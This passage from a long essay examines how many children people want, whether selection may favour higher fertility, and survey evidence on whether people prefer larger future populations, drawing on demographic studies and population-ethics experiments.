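| American adults, 2025 | 15% |
| Women in Nigeria, 2025 | 21% |
| Men in Nigeria, 2025 | 30% |
| Women in southern Ethiopia | at least 22% (five or more) |

Anyone who wants descendants without limit should be somewhere in these groups, but so is everyone who would simply like four children.

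### Ideals in richer countries and richer times

As the United States grew richer, Americans came to favour smaller families. The mean ideal number of children was 3.6 in 1936 and stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 until 1967. It dropped to 2.8 by 1973 and has been between 2.4 and 2.7 since. Gallup's *Americans, in Theory, Think Larger Families Are Ideal* reports that in 2018, 49 per cent of Americans with incomes under $30,000 thought three or more children ideal, compared with 38 per cent of those with incomes of $75,000 or more.

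The sharpest change came between 1967 and 1971, when the share favouring three or more children fell from 70 to 52 per cent. The cost of having a child is very unlikely to have risen enough in four years to explain this. Gallup suggests that people had come to fear overpopulation, the subject of the 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*, and that women's changing roles may also have mattered. If fear of overpopulation caused the drop, some respondents were giving the family size they thought best for the world, which may differ from the number of children they wanted for themselves.

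Recent surveys also suggest that Gallup's question is a poor guide to what people want for themselves. The mean ideal rose from 2.5 children in 2011 to 2.7 in 2018 and has stayed there, but young Americans now plan to have fewer children. Pew Research Center's *U.S. adults in their 20s and 30s plan to have fewer children* adds the children people already have to those they still plan to have. The average total fell from 2.3 in 2012 to 1.8 in 2023 among adults aged 20 to 39. Among women aged 20 to 24 it fell from 2.3 to 1.5, and the share who had or planned at least one child fell from 93 to 66 per cent.

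Sobotka and Beaujouan found that European countries with larger ideal family sizes gradually moved towards an ideal of two children. Ideals there seem to have levelled off at about two instead of falling towards zero, although by 2012 more women were naming one child and fewer were naming three. If people always wanted more children, and answered without considering the money and time needed to raise them, greater wealth would give them no reason to name a smaller number. They might do so if they considered the rising value of their time.

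### Pritchett's argument

Pritchett, then an economist at the World Bank, asked why women in some poor countries had eight children and women in others had two or three. He argued that women in high-fertility countries had more children mainly because they wanted more. Supporters of family planning programmes instead blamed a shortage of contraception.

To test this, he compared each country's total fertility rate with a "desired" rate, which leaves out births beyond the number a woman calls ideal. Across 57 surveys, the desired rate accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in actual fertility. Where the desired rate was one child higher, the actual rate was about 0.93 higher.

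Mothers may be reluctant to say they had a child they didn't want, which would make desired and actual fertility look more similar than they are. Pritchett therefore tried a second measure, based only on whether women wanted another child, and it accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries. Many mothers also said their ideal number of children was smaller than the number they had, including 70 per cent of women with six or more children in Trinidad and Tobago.

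Easier access to contraception did not seem to change how many children women wanted. In an experiment in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, family planning workers visited every household in some villages every two weeks with advice and supplies. Between 1975 and 1990, the average number of children women in those villages considered ideal fell from 4.4 to 3.1. In the comparison villages it fell by the same amount, from 4.5 to 3.2.

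Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agree that social and economic change matters a great deal, but reject Pritchett's conclusion that family planning programmes have little effect. Casterline (2009), in *Demographic Transition and Unwanted Fertility*, reports that they also pointed out a flaw in his main measure. Pritchett calculated desired fertility from actual births, so the two are bound to move together to some extent.

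Casterline repeated the comparison with 238 surveys and got almost the same result, 91 per cent. With a measure less open to this objection, the figure was 83 per cent. He also studied changes in fertility over time in 44 countries. In the median country, fewer wanted births accounted for 74 per cent of the decline, and fewer unwanted births for the rest. In a quarter of the countries, fewer wanted births accounted for half or less.

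Even these figures may understate how much better women became at avoiding unwanted births. If 40 of every 100 women want no more children and a tenth of them give birth each year, there are 4 unwanted births a year. If 60 later want no more and a twentieth of them give birth each year, there are 3. The risk has halved, but unwanted births have fallen by only a quarter because more women are at risk. After allowing for this, Casterline concludes that the falling risk of unwanted births contributed at least as much to the decline as falling birth rates among women who wanted another child.

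Both sides' findings count against the idea that people have always wanted as many children as they could get. In Thailand and Colombia, nearly nine in ten women with four living children wanted no more. In Cameroon only 3 per cent of mothers of four wanted to stop, but women there wanted about eight children. If Casterline is right, unwanted births also accounted for much of the high fertility of the past.

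Pritchett's result doesn't separate people's taste for children from their circumstances, however. Women in Cameroon and Sri Lanka differed in schooling, in the work open to them and in how many of their children died. Pritchett thinks such conditions shape how many children people want. His figure of about 90 per cent therefore suggests that women had roughly the number they wanted under the conditions they faced, but it doesn't show how many they would want under very different ones.

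### Why people in rich countries have fewer children than they want

Gallup contrasts the ideal of 2.7 children in its polling with an American fertility rate of 1.6. Part of this gap comes from comparing an ideal for families in general with the birth rate of a single year, which drops when women delay having children. The gap is smaller when researchers follow one generation. In Pew's data, women aged 20 to 24 in 2002 had or planned 2.4 children on average, and by 2023, in their early forties, they had 1.9.

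In *The Gap Between Lifetime Fertility Intentions and Completed Fertility*, Beaujouan and Berghammer (2019) made the same kind of comparison for women in 19 European countries and the United States, most of them born in the early 1970s. In every country, these women had fewer children than they had intended in their early twenties. The shortfall was 0.28 children per woman in Austria and more than 0.6 in Italy, Greece and Spain.

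Austria's shortfall comes almost entirely from women who had no children. Only 5.8 per cent of young Austrian women intended to remain childless, but 19.9 per cent did. Women who intended to have children planned an average of 2.07, and those who became mothers had an average of 2.08. Childlessness also accounts for much of the shortfall in Italy and Spain, where it exceeded intentions by around 20 percentage points. If those additional childless women had each had two children, the gap of just over 0.6 children per woman would have been about 0.4 smaller.

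Some of these women never found a suitable partner, or had one who wanted fewer children. Others put off having children until they could no longer conceive. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway group many of the remaining causes as conflicts with other goals, such as a career or a certain standard of living. These conflicts seem worst for educated women in countries where it is hard to combine work and family. In Spain and Switzerland, highly educated women had an average of 0.9 fewer children than they intended, compared with 0.3 fewer for women with little education.

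Some people who end up with fewer children than they planned don't see this as a loss. Beaujouan and Berghammer caution that young adults asked about family size may describe a standard family rather than a firm plan. Estimates of how many people have fewer children than they want also depend on the question asked. Casterline and Han, in *Unrealized fertility*, studied women aged 44 to 48 in 78 countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, 45 per cent had fewer children than their ideal, but only 18 per cent said they wanted another. In South Asia, the figures were 13 and 2 per cent. Some women near the end of their fertile years may have said no because they knew that another child was unlikely.

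### If everyone had the number they name

People can want more children than they have without wanting ever more. To see how the population would change if people had the number they say they want, suppose that every woman in this and each later generation has the average number named in a survey, and that a generation lasts 30 years. Replacement requires 2.1 children per woman, so a population whose women have 2.7 grows by a factor of 2.7/2.1, or about 1.29, per generation.

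| Survey answer | Children per woman | Growth per year | Population after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for a family, United States (Gallup) | 2.7 | 0.84% | 12 times as large |
| Ideal in most of Europe (Sobotka and Beaujouan) | 2.2 | 0.16% | 1.6 times as large |
| Plans of young Americans (Pew Research Center) | 1.8 | −0.51% | about a fifth as large |
| Ideal of Shanghai couples | 1.72 | −0.66% | about a seventh as large |

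If Americans had the number of children they call ideal, their fertility rate would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. That is a large change for a country, but far smaller than a taste for ever more descendants would produce. In the first section's example, a woman becomes a hundred times richer while the price of a child stays the same. She chooses 200 children if her taste for them is logarithmic, and 22 even if it is bounded.

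If the whole world averaged 2.7 children per woman for a thousand years, though, today's eight billion people would become about 35 trillion. The population would grow this much because each generation repeats the choice, even though nobody wants more than a few children or wants more as they get richer. A limited desire for children therefore does not guarantee a small population. Whether people settle on a number above or below 2.1 matters at least as much, and the answers in the American surveys include both.

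### What people assume when they answer

The number of children people say they want is good evidence of a limit to their desire only if they weren't already taking today's costs into account. UNFPA's survey suggests that many were. In *The fertility fallacy* (2025), more than half of respondents said that worries about money would probably lead them to have fewer children. Yet only 11 per cent of adults of childbearing age expected to have fewer than they wanted, and 7 per cent expected more. Many people may have already lowered their wishes to fit their circumstances, which would reconcile these answers. They may also have been too optimistic about having the number they wanted. According to Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway, among people over 50 in the same survey, the share with fewer children than they had wanted ranged from 19 per cent in Nigeria to 40 per cent in Indonesia.

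Economic hardship can lower the number of children people consider ideal, as well as the number they have. N-IUSSP's *The decline of family size ideals and the Great Recession in Europe* reports that ideal family size fell in Greece during the recession while actual family size stayed the same. In Italy, which also had a deep recession, the ideal held steady. If losing income can lower the ideal, a large gain might raise it, but in the United States the ideal fell over the long rise in incomes.

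Parents may also adjust their ideals to match the families they have. In the Shanghai survey, couples with one child gave an average ideal of 1.61 children, and couples with two gave 2.06. Either parents had adjusted their ideals to the number they had, or couples who wanted two were more likely to have had two. Pritchett's second measure suggests that such adjustment has little effect on comparisons between countries, but the adjustment could still distort a particular parent's answer.

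Asking people about their own ideal avoids one of these problems, because a person might think two children best for most families but want five. In the 2011 European survey, personal ideals were higher than ideals for families in general in many countries, especially among women, but by a few tenths of a child at most. The general question therefore does not seem to have missed a widespread wish for very large families in Europe.

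A choice experiment comes closer to separating the wish for children from their cost. In *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*, Behrman, Marshall and Keusch asked 1,785 American women aged 18 to 35 which families they preferred, using descriptions that varied the number of children, finances, working hours and relationship status. Women did not clearly prefer two children over none, one or three, but they did prefer two children over four. Being married and able to pay the bills mattered more to them than having two children.

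The dislike of four-child families is useful evidence because the descriptions stated how well off each family was, so respondents did not have to assume that a larger family would struggle to pay its bills. But they could still imagine the extra work, and none of the families was rich enough to hand most of it to someone else.

Other questions remove only some of the obstacles. *Stability and change in personal fertility ideals among US women* uses a question that asks women how many children they would have if they could "choose exactly the number", and lets them give any number. That wording sets aside infertility and accidental pregnancies, but it doesn't mention money or time. A more revealing question would ask people to suppose that they would stay healthy and fertile for centuries, that children cost them nothing, and that they could spend as much or as little time as they wished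 on each child. Someone who wants two children and no more would still say two, while someone with a logarithmic taste for children would name a far larger number. The surveys' standard questions also ask only about a person's own children, so they don't measure how many people would like hundreds of grandchildren or a family line that never dies out.

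## Whether selection will favour people who want more children

Surveys and family sizes are evidence about what people alive now want. Later generations may want larger families, because people who want many children tend to have more of them and may pass on that desire. If they do, a desire for ever more descendants could become common even if it is very rare today.

### What evolution left people wanting

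Natural selection spreads inherited traits that lead to more surviving descendants, whether or not people want descendants. Our ancestors had babies because they enjoyed sex, and kept those babies alive because they loved them. Ambition also helped people leave descendants, since in many pre-industrial societies men of higher status had more children. Today people can have sex without having babies, and they gain status mostly through schooling and work, so they can satisfy all these desires with two children. This would also explain why so few men use easy ways of having many offspring, such as donating sperm.

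Another explanation is that small families produce more descendants in the long run. Parents of two can give each child a better start. If those children do well and have larger families, the parents might end up with more descendants than parents of five. In that case, parents who stop at two could be acting as if they wanted as many descendants as possible.

*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. It used Swedish registers to trace their descendants up to 2009.

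Small families helped descendants to get ahead. Compared with cohort members from families with seven or more children, those from families with one or two had better school marks, were more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The benefit was largest in families that were already well off. Some of it lasted for generations but faded. The size of the original family explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among cohort members and only 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

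People who had more children still left more descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated each cohort member's long-term genetic contribution by adding up the children that living descendants could still expect to have, giving less weight to more distant descendants. This contribution rose in a straight line with the number of children the cohort member had, even among the largest families, although the average cohort member had only 1.7 children.

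Limiting family size may have left people with more descendants under other conditions. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, cites research by Galor and Klemp on pre-industrial Quebec, where moderately fertile settlers had the most descendants after several generations. The Swedish result fits the anthropologist Kaplan's theory that people evolved to pursue wealth and status because these once helped children survive and reproduce. People still pursue them, and limit their families to do so, even though nearly all children now survive.

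The Uppsala study covers one cohort from one part of a country with a generous welfare state. It also doesn't show what parents believed, and a few may have hoped that a small family would eventually lead to more descendants. But if the result holds in other rich countries, a small family is a poor way to get many descendants, and most people who choose one probably want something else. It also means that any inherited tendency towards larger families should spread, because people who have more children also have more descendants in later generations.

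### The dispute over genetic fitness

Many writers on AI safety compare natural selection with the training of an AI, and they disagree about what this history shows. The AI researcher Nate Soares holds that selection shaped humans for genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives it helps, yet humans do not care about fitness as such. In his account, they love sex and their children, but they invented condoms when they understood how sex leads to births. An AI trained for one goal might likewise end up with different ones.

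Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the outcome matters more than the motive. He estimates that humans are over ten thousand times as successful as a typical great ape species. He also thinks some people, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines, have consciously wanted a long line of descendants. One commenter objects that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others in the same population, and that people often knowingly pass up chances to spread their own. Another answers that this measure would count a gene as successful even if it drove the whole species close to extinction.

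Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questions whether selection ever targeted fitness. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths became common because they were harder for birds to see. When the air cleared, light moths did better again. In Sotala's view, selection favoured particular colours at particular times, and fitness measures how strongly it did so. In humans, selection favoured several desires, including the desires to have children and to care for them, and most adults still have or want children.

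Sotala also points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Foragers who had to carry small children from camp to camp often killed or abandoned newborns. Anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Farmers, who could put children to work, had larger families.

None of this suggests that people commonly want as many descendants as possible. Cannell's numbers show that humans became very numerous, which could happen without anyone wanting it. Sotala describes a real desire for children that depends on circumstances and competes with other desires. But Cannell adds that if too many people stopped reproducing, the genes of those who consciously want descendants would become more common. That would make today's low fertility temporary.

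### How family size passes from parents to children

Selection can raise fertility only if people from larger families tend to have more children themselves. They do, but the link is modest. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, describes early research on the British upper classes that found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers' and daughters' family sizes. A correlation of 1 would mean that one predicted the other perfectly.

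The link between parents' and children's family size also changes over time. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France it weakened by half between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s. Most studies of other rich countries found that it stayed the same or grew stronger. Vogl studied mothers and daughters in 40 developing countries and found that the link broke down when fertility began to fall. In many places it reversed, and women with more siblings had fewer children. These women often came from better-off families and had more schooling, and educated women were the first to have small families.

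Genes partly explain why relatives tend to have similar numbers of children. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (2018), Collins and Page review studies of twins and other relatives and estimate that genetic differences explain about 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in family size in modern populations. This share, called heritability, seems to have been close to zero before the demographic transition, perhaps because selection had already removed most genes that lowered fertility. Contraception and new careers may then have caused other genetic differences to affect family size.

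Collins and Page note that these genes could affect how careful people are, how easily they attract a partner or how easily they conceive, as well as how many children they want. Selection for carelessness with contraception, for example, would raise the birth rate without making anyone want a larger family. But one American study that Collins and Page cite found that the desires, ideals and expectations behind family size are also heritable, with heritability estimates between 0.24 and 0.76.

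### Models of a recovery in fertility

In *What if fertility decline isn't permanent?*, Burger and DeLong (2016) criticise demographers for assuming that low fertility will last. They argue that this is suspect on evolutionary grounds, because genes influence fertility and people respond to changing social and ecological conditions.

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) simulates how fertility might recover after falling. In its first model, people inherit a preference for a large or a small family but can act on it only if at least one of their role models lives that way. Fertility is high at first, even though 80 per cent of people would prefer a small family (Colleran, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 2016). Once small families appear, they spread quickly and fertility falls. People who still prefer large families then have more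 children than everyone else, and fertility rises again. The simulation covers 25 generations, or about 750 years if a generation lasts 30 years (Royal Society, *A fertile future?*, 2014).

In the second model, new lifestyles keep appearing and some children do not share their parents' preferences. Fertility still recovers, but not to its original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility can last if culture keeps producing new lifestyles with few children. Many such lifestyles have appeared in the last two centuries, and nobody knows whether new ones will keep appearing.

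Collins and Page make a numerical forecast. They start from the fact that large families contribute more children to the next generation. If one woman has one child and another has three, the women have two each on average, but the average child grows up in a family of 2.5. Write *f* for the average number of children per woman, θ for the average family size from the children's point of view and *h*² for heritability. From one generation to the next, fertility then changes by

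*h*²(θ − *f*).

Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births occur at random at a constant average rate. θ then equals *f* + 1, so with a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation. At that rate, a country with 1.5 births per woman returns to 2.1 in two generations.

They applied this to countries where fertility had already finished falling. In their central forecast, the world's fertility rate at the end of the century is 2.21, compared with 1.82 under the United Nations' method, and the population reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Europe's rate rises to 2.46.

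So far fertility has kept falling. The UN already puts the world's fertility rate at about 2.25 children per woman, a level the forecast did not show until late in the century, and fertility in France and the Nordic countries has fallen a long way since 2010. Collins and Page had warned that new cultural changes could delay the recovery. Selection may still be pushing fertility up, but if so, other changes have recently outweighed it.

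Selection may also raise fertility less than Collins and Page assumed. Vogl estimates that in countries with fewer than three births per woman, differences in the previous generation's family sizes raise the fertility rate by about 4 per cent. At 2.5 births per woman, that is an increase of 0.1 children, a third of the rise per generation in Collins and Page's model.

Their forecast also depends on each generation's gain in fertility adding to the last, which genetic gains can do but learned ones may not. If people took 30 per cent of their family size from their parents and 70 per cent from a fixed social norm of 1.3 children, fertility would rise from 1.3 to 1.6 after one generation and 1.69 after two, then level off at about 1.73. Each generation would still come disproportionately from large families, but fertility would stay below replacement level.

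Critics of these models point out that a high-fertility group may not grow even if most of its children take after their parents. If women in the group have 1.2 daughters each and 80 per cent of those daughters follow their mothers, each woman has only 0.96 successors on average. If women outside the group have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join the group, the whole population still shrinks by about 1.3 per cent per generation.

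High-fertility groups have also been having fewer children. In survey data from 48 mostly developing countries, fertility has declined in all but two. Religious Americans have larger families than other Americans, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about a fifth fewer children on average than women born in the 1940s. If fertility in every group eventually falls below replacement level, selection among the groups will slow the decline in population but not stop it.

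### Small groups that grow fast

A group that continues to have large families, and whose children stay in it, could still reverse the decline in fertility within a few centuries. Suppose 1 per cent of a population belongs to such a group, which grows by 3 per cent a year, while the rest of the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. If a generation lasts 30 years, these rates correspond to about 5.1 children per woman in the group and 1.6 outside it.

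If nobody leaves, the group makes up half the population after 116 years. The total population falls to 54 per cent of its original size after about 89 years, then grows again as the group's growth exceeds the decline in the rest of the population. It passes its original size after about 147 years.

The results change greatly if members leave and adopt the majority's birth rate:

| Members who leave | Group's share after 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years | Total population after 300 years (start = 100) |
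|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 97% | 99.9% | about 7,100 |
| 10% of each generation | 26% | 85% | 91% | about 2,700 |
| 2% a year (45% of each generation) | 7% | 26% | 45% | 44 |
| 4% a year (70% of each generation) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 5.5 |

When 2 per cent of a high-fertility group leave each year, the group still grows by 1 per cent a year, but so many former members join the majority that the group's share of the population never passes half. When 4 per cent leave, the group shrinks as fast as everyone else, despite its large families. In the long run, the most important factor is whether its women have more than replacement fertility after subtracting the children who leave.

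The economist Robin Hanson expects groups of this kind to shape the long-term future. He predicts in *Future Fertility* that a substantial part of the population will eventually have an inherited inclination to double its numbers at least once a century, which takes growth of only 0.7 per cent a year. He also thinks the economy must eventually grow more slowly than this, in which case income per person would fall, perhaps to subsistence.

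Hanson compares today's insular, high-fertility groups with the early Christians, who by his account took over the Roman Empire mainly by doubling their numbers every 40 years for three centuries. His critics attribute more of that growth to conversion. If they are right, a way of life can spread without large families, and a low-fertility majority could likewise convert the children of high-fertility groups.

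Insular groups are better protected against this. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, reportedly keep about nine in ten of their children, and the share who leave seems to have fallen over the generations. Selection may make such a group more insular, because the people who find its way of life hardest to bear leave and raise their children elsewhere. The online debate *demography and destiny*, about whether the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews will become majorities, includes the objection that fertility falls in such groups too, as it has among Mormons. A group that grew from 1 per cent to a majority would also find it harder to live apart, since it would have to do much of the economic work that others now do for it.

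I think the table is a strong reason not to assume that low fertility is permanent, because only one of the world's many religious communities needs to combine high fertility with low losses for long enough. But the table is much weaker evidence that people will come to want ever more descendants. A group whose members want five children and no more can grow to be most of a population in which everyone else wants two, even though its members would not use greater wealth to have fifty.

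### Saving as well as births

Wealth can also become concentrated among people with particular values. MacAskill and Moorhouse, of Forethought, suggest that people who care about the distant future will save more, because their money can then help more people later. They may also have more children for similar reasons. Free choices about saving and fertility might therefore favour altruistic values in the long run.

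Patient people could gain influence by saving, even without having large families. Suppose they own 1 per cent of all wealth and theirs grows by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 1 per cent. They would own half of all wealth after about 234 years, however many children they have. This matters for the size of the future population because a few very rich people who want ever more descendants could create most of it.

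But patience can serve almost any goal. Someone might save for centuries to have more descendants, to spread a religion or to own more galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore doubt that this process would reliably lead to good values. They also warn that it may not have time to work if people make the major decisions soon and those decisions last.

### How long today's preferences will last

Selection probably won't change how many children people want by much over the next few decades. In the example without losses, the fast-growing group makes up only about 3 per cent of the population after 30 years. Even Collins and Page's model adds only 0.3 children per woman in that time. Culture can change preferences much faster, as it did when the American ideal family size dropped between 1967 and 1971.

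Today's low birth rates are a poor guide to fertility over several centuries, and selection could act sooner if raising children took very little money or time. At present, someone who wants hundreds of children usually has only a few more than other people, if any, because each child takes so much of both. Suppose those limits disappeared, and one person in a million wanted and had 200 children while everyone else had two. If every child inherited the parent's taste, the people who wanted 200 would make up half the population after three generations. If only half the children inherited it, they would be close to half after four. Nobody has shown that such a taste passes from parent to child, and a society might not allow families of this size. But the calculation shows that even a taste this rare could become common within a few generations.

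The sooner people make lasting decisions about resources and population, the better today's preferences predict what they will want. If they decide within the next few decades, perhaps with the help of very powerful AI, they will want much the same things as people today. If they wait for centuries, the groups that grew fastest in the meantime may have most of the votes or wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the possibility that humanity never makes such decisions, and evolutionary forces determine the long-term future instead.

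An early decision might not stop selection. Suppose people agreed on a permanent rule that everyone may have as many children as they like but must share their own resources with them. People who wanted more descendants would still become more numerous, though their children would each start with less. To preserve the influence of today's preferences, a lasting decision would have to limit the number of people or fix who controls the resources.

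## Whether people want a larger population

People would have to make a lasting decision about population size collectively, and they may not vote the way they choose for their own families. Someone who stops at two children could still want a world with many more people in it.

### A larger population as a shared good

If each of the world's eight billion people would pay a hundredth of a cent for one more happy person to exist, together they would pay $800,000, which is more than most parents spend on a child. But the parents would bear almost all of the cost, and adding a happy person to the world would be worth only a fiftieth of a cent to the two of them, so nobody would have a third child for that reason.

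Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they contribute to it. Each person then has a reason to leave the contributing to others, so a society may go without something that everyone in it wants. If a larger population is a public good, we should expect people to have small families whether or not they want the population to grow.

Even a wish this weak would matter a lot in a collective decision. If its value grows in proportion to the number of people added, a billion more people would be worth $100,000 to each person alive. People with such a preference should care a great deal about policies that affect the size of the population, even if the preference has little effect on their own families.

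Governments can make everyone share a cost, but they seldom count extra people as a benefit. The Economist describes a 1981 study in which W. Brian Arthur estimated that for every 100 people killed on the road, society also loses 32 children they would have had. Calculations of how much to spend on road safety almost never include those children. Britain's guidelines on infertility treatment consider the benefit to the mother but not the value of the child's life. Governments worry about low birth rates mainly because of the effects on everyone else, such as strained public finances. This is only indirect evidence of what the public wants, since most voters have probably never thought about these methods.

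### Adding one happy person

Researchers can ask people directly whether a larger population would be better. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, report nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. They rated how the world would change if it gained one more person, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. For a person with a neutral life it was 4.23, slightly above no change.

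In a second experiment, 369 people rated the addition of one person to either an empty world or one that already held ten billion. About half considered adding a happy person and the rest an unhappy one. Adding a happy person received an average rating of 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. Participants thought an extra happy life improved both worlds, but improved the populated one less.

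The economist Dean Spears reached a similar result in *The Asymmetry of population ethics* (2020), which described a couple deciding whether to have another child. The study tested the view that a child's likely suffering is a reason against having it but its likely happiness is no reason in favour. According to Caviola and colleagues, only 15 per cent of respondents took this view, and nearly 75 per cent thought both the likely suffering and the likely happiness were morally relevant.

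It is hard to get people to think only about the new person. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an online summary of the Caviola experiments, suggests that respondents may call an extra happy life good because they imagine it benefiting parents and society. But participants gave their highest ratings to a happy person in an empty world, where nobody else could benefit. A reviewer quoted in The Unjournal's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* has only weak confidence in the result because people's answers may also depend on which populations they can choose between.

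### Whether the answers grow with the numbers

People who welcome one more happy person may not want billions more, so Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between two civilisations, one ten times as large as the other. Both would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation or resource shortages. About half the participants compared civilisations of happy people, and the rest compared civilisations of unhappy people. Everyone then compared civilisations of people with neutral lives. In the table, 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 is no preference, and 7 is a strong preference for the larger.

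| Sizes compared | Happy people | Neutral lives | Unhappy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred ten thousand happy people to one thousand, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median participant named 1.5 million as the ideal size for a happy civilisation, fewer than live in many cities. Some may have assumed that other humans lived elsewhere, because the instructions did not rule this out.

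On the total view, a larger happy civilisation is always better, and the size of a neutral one makes no difference. Participants' answers for happy civilisations were only a quarter to half a point higher than for neutral ones of the same size. So most of the change between the rows seems to come from how people feel about size itself rather than from the happiness of the extra people. People did respond to large numbers when the lives were bad, since their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the civilisations grew.

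*The long term future an attitude survey*, carried out for a book by William MacAskill, gave 403 college-educated Americans much the same choice. They had just read a passage arguing that we should create as many wonderful lives as we can without making existing people worse off, but their average answer was still 3.56 on the same scale, slightly in favour of one billion people over ten billion. Of the respondents, 74 strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, 34 strongly preferred the larger, and 125 were indifferent.

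Many of those who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation didn't accept that the question had ruled out resource depletion and overpopulation. They most often said the smaller one would have more resources or be less crowded. If they object to crowding, they might welcome a larger population once they saw that everyone had enough space. But that would only remove an objection, and most respondents gave no reason to want a larger population. Even among the 75 people who strongly hoped that humanity would spread to other solar systems, only one said it was so that more people could exist. They mostly mentioned discovery or survival.

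Earlier experiments by Spears found somewhat more support for large populations. In one, people ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more". Caviola and colleagues report that 46 per cent thought the larger population better if everyone had an excellent life, and 35 per cent if everyone had a good life. When the lives were bad, 69 per cent preferred the smaller population. Spears concludes that many but not all participants would favour more people living good lives if this lowered average well-being only slightly or not at all.

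In the attitude survey, 34 of the 403 respondents (about 8 per cent) strongly preferred ten billion, and 23 of those 34 said they wanted more happy people. This moral wish seems far more common than the wish to have dozens of children, which is very rare even among billionaires. But people can state a preference in a survey without giving anything up. On average, the same respondents rated their agreement that we should do more for future generations at 6.03 out of 7, but their willingness to pay higher taxes for it at only 4.25.

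### Average and total happiness

In practice a larger population might also be less happy on average. Caviola and colleagues tested this trade-off with a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). In one experiment, participants preferred 100,000 people at +90 to a thousand people at +100, and were roughly indifferent when the larger population was at +70.

Participants preferred a thousand people with happiness of +100 each even to a billion people at +50 each. On the total view, the billion are 500,000 times as good, because their happiness adds up to 50 billion and the thousand's to only 100,000. Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion hardly changed the answers. If people applied a linear preference to total happiness, this ten-thousandfold increase should have changed them a great deal.

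Participants told to think long and hard gave answers slightly closer to the total view than those told to follow their gut reaction. For the choice between a thousand people at +100 and a billion at +50, the average was 2.91 for gut reactions and 3.55 for careful thought, where 4 would mean that the two populations were equally good. So people's considered preferences may favour large populations more than their quick answers do, though a few minutes' thought in an online survey is weak evidence of what they would want after years of reflection.

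Some of the answers look like mistakes. Participants tended to think that a world of a thousand people at −100 would improve if it gained another thousand at −90, who would raise the average but would also suffer terribly. Few philosophers would accept this. In another experiment, only 47 per cent of participants recognised that populations such as 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40 had the same total happiness. Those who calculated the totals correctly still preferred the happier, smaller population, so poor arithmetic can't fully explain the preference.

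People are even more reluctant when they imagine creating a population themselves. Caviola and colleagues asked what share of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than nothing, if happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, and the average answer was about 62 per cent. But Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a study in which people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. Someone who weighed happiness and suffering equally would press it as soon as happy lives outnumbered unhappy ones.

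### How bad people think extinction would be

Someone who wanted as many happy people as possible would usually consider human extinction a far greater loss than the deaths it caused, because it would prevent all future lives. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), about 69 per cent of 185 American participants and 70 per cent of 143 Chinese participants said that human extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Between a fifth and a quarter of each group said it would be neither good nor bad.

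Their reasons had little to do with the number of future lives lost. The most popular were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Another group of Americans ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight priorities for society, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent. Someone who counted trillions of possible future lives would probably rank a risk that high first.

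In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most did not think extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed it to recover. On the total view the difference could be enormous, because the survivors might have trillions of descendants.

People may care more about humanity continuing than about how many humans there are. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a long-lasting humanity with few people alive at a time, such as one million for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived one with more. For as long as it survived, a small population could satisfy the wish for humanity to continue.

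Americans also don't seem very worried about falling birth rates. Population Connection's *Americans Want Small Families, Aren’t Concerned About Declining Birth Rates* reports on a poll of 1,418 adults in October 2024. The group campaigns on population growth and commissioned the poll, so its interpretation should be treated with some caution. Someone could also be unconcerned about birth rates and still think a larger population would be better.

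### Total, neutral and bounded views

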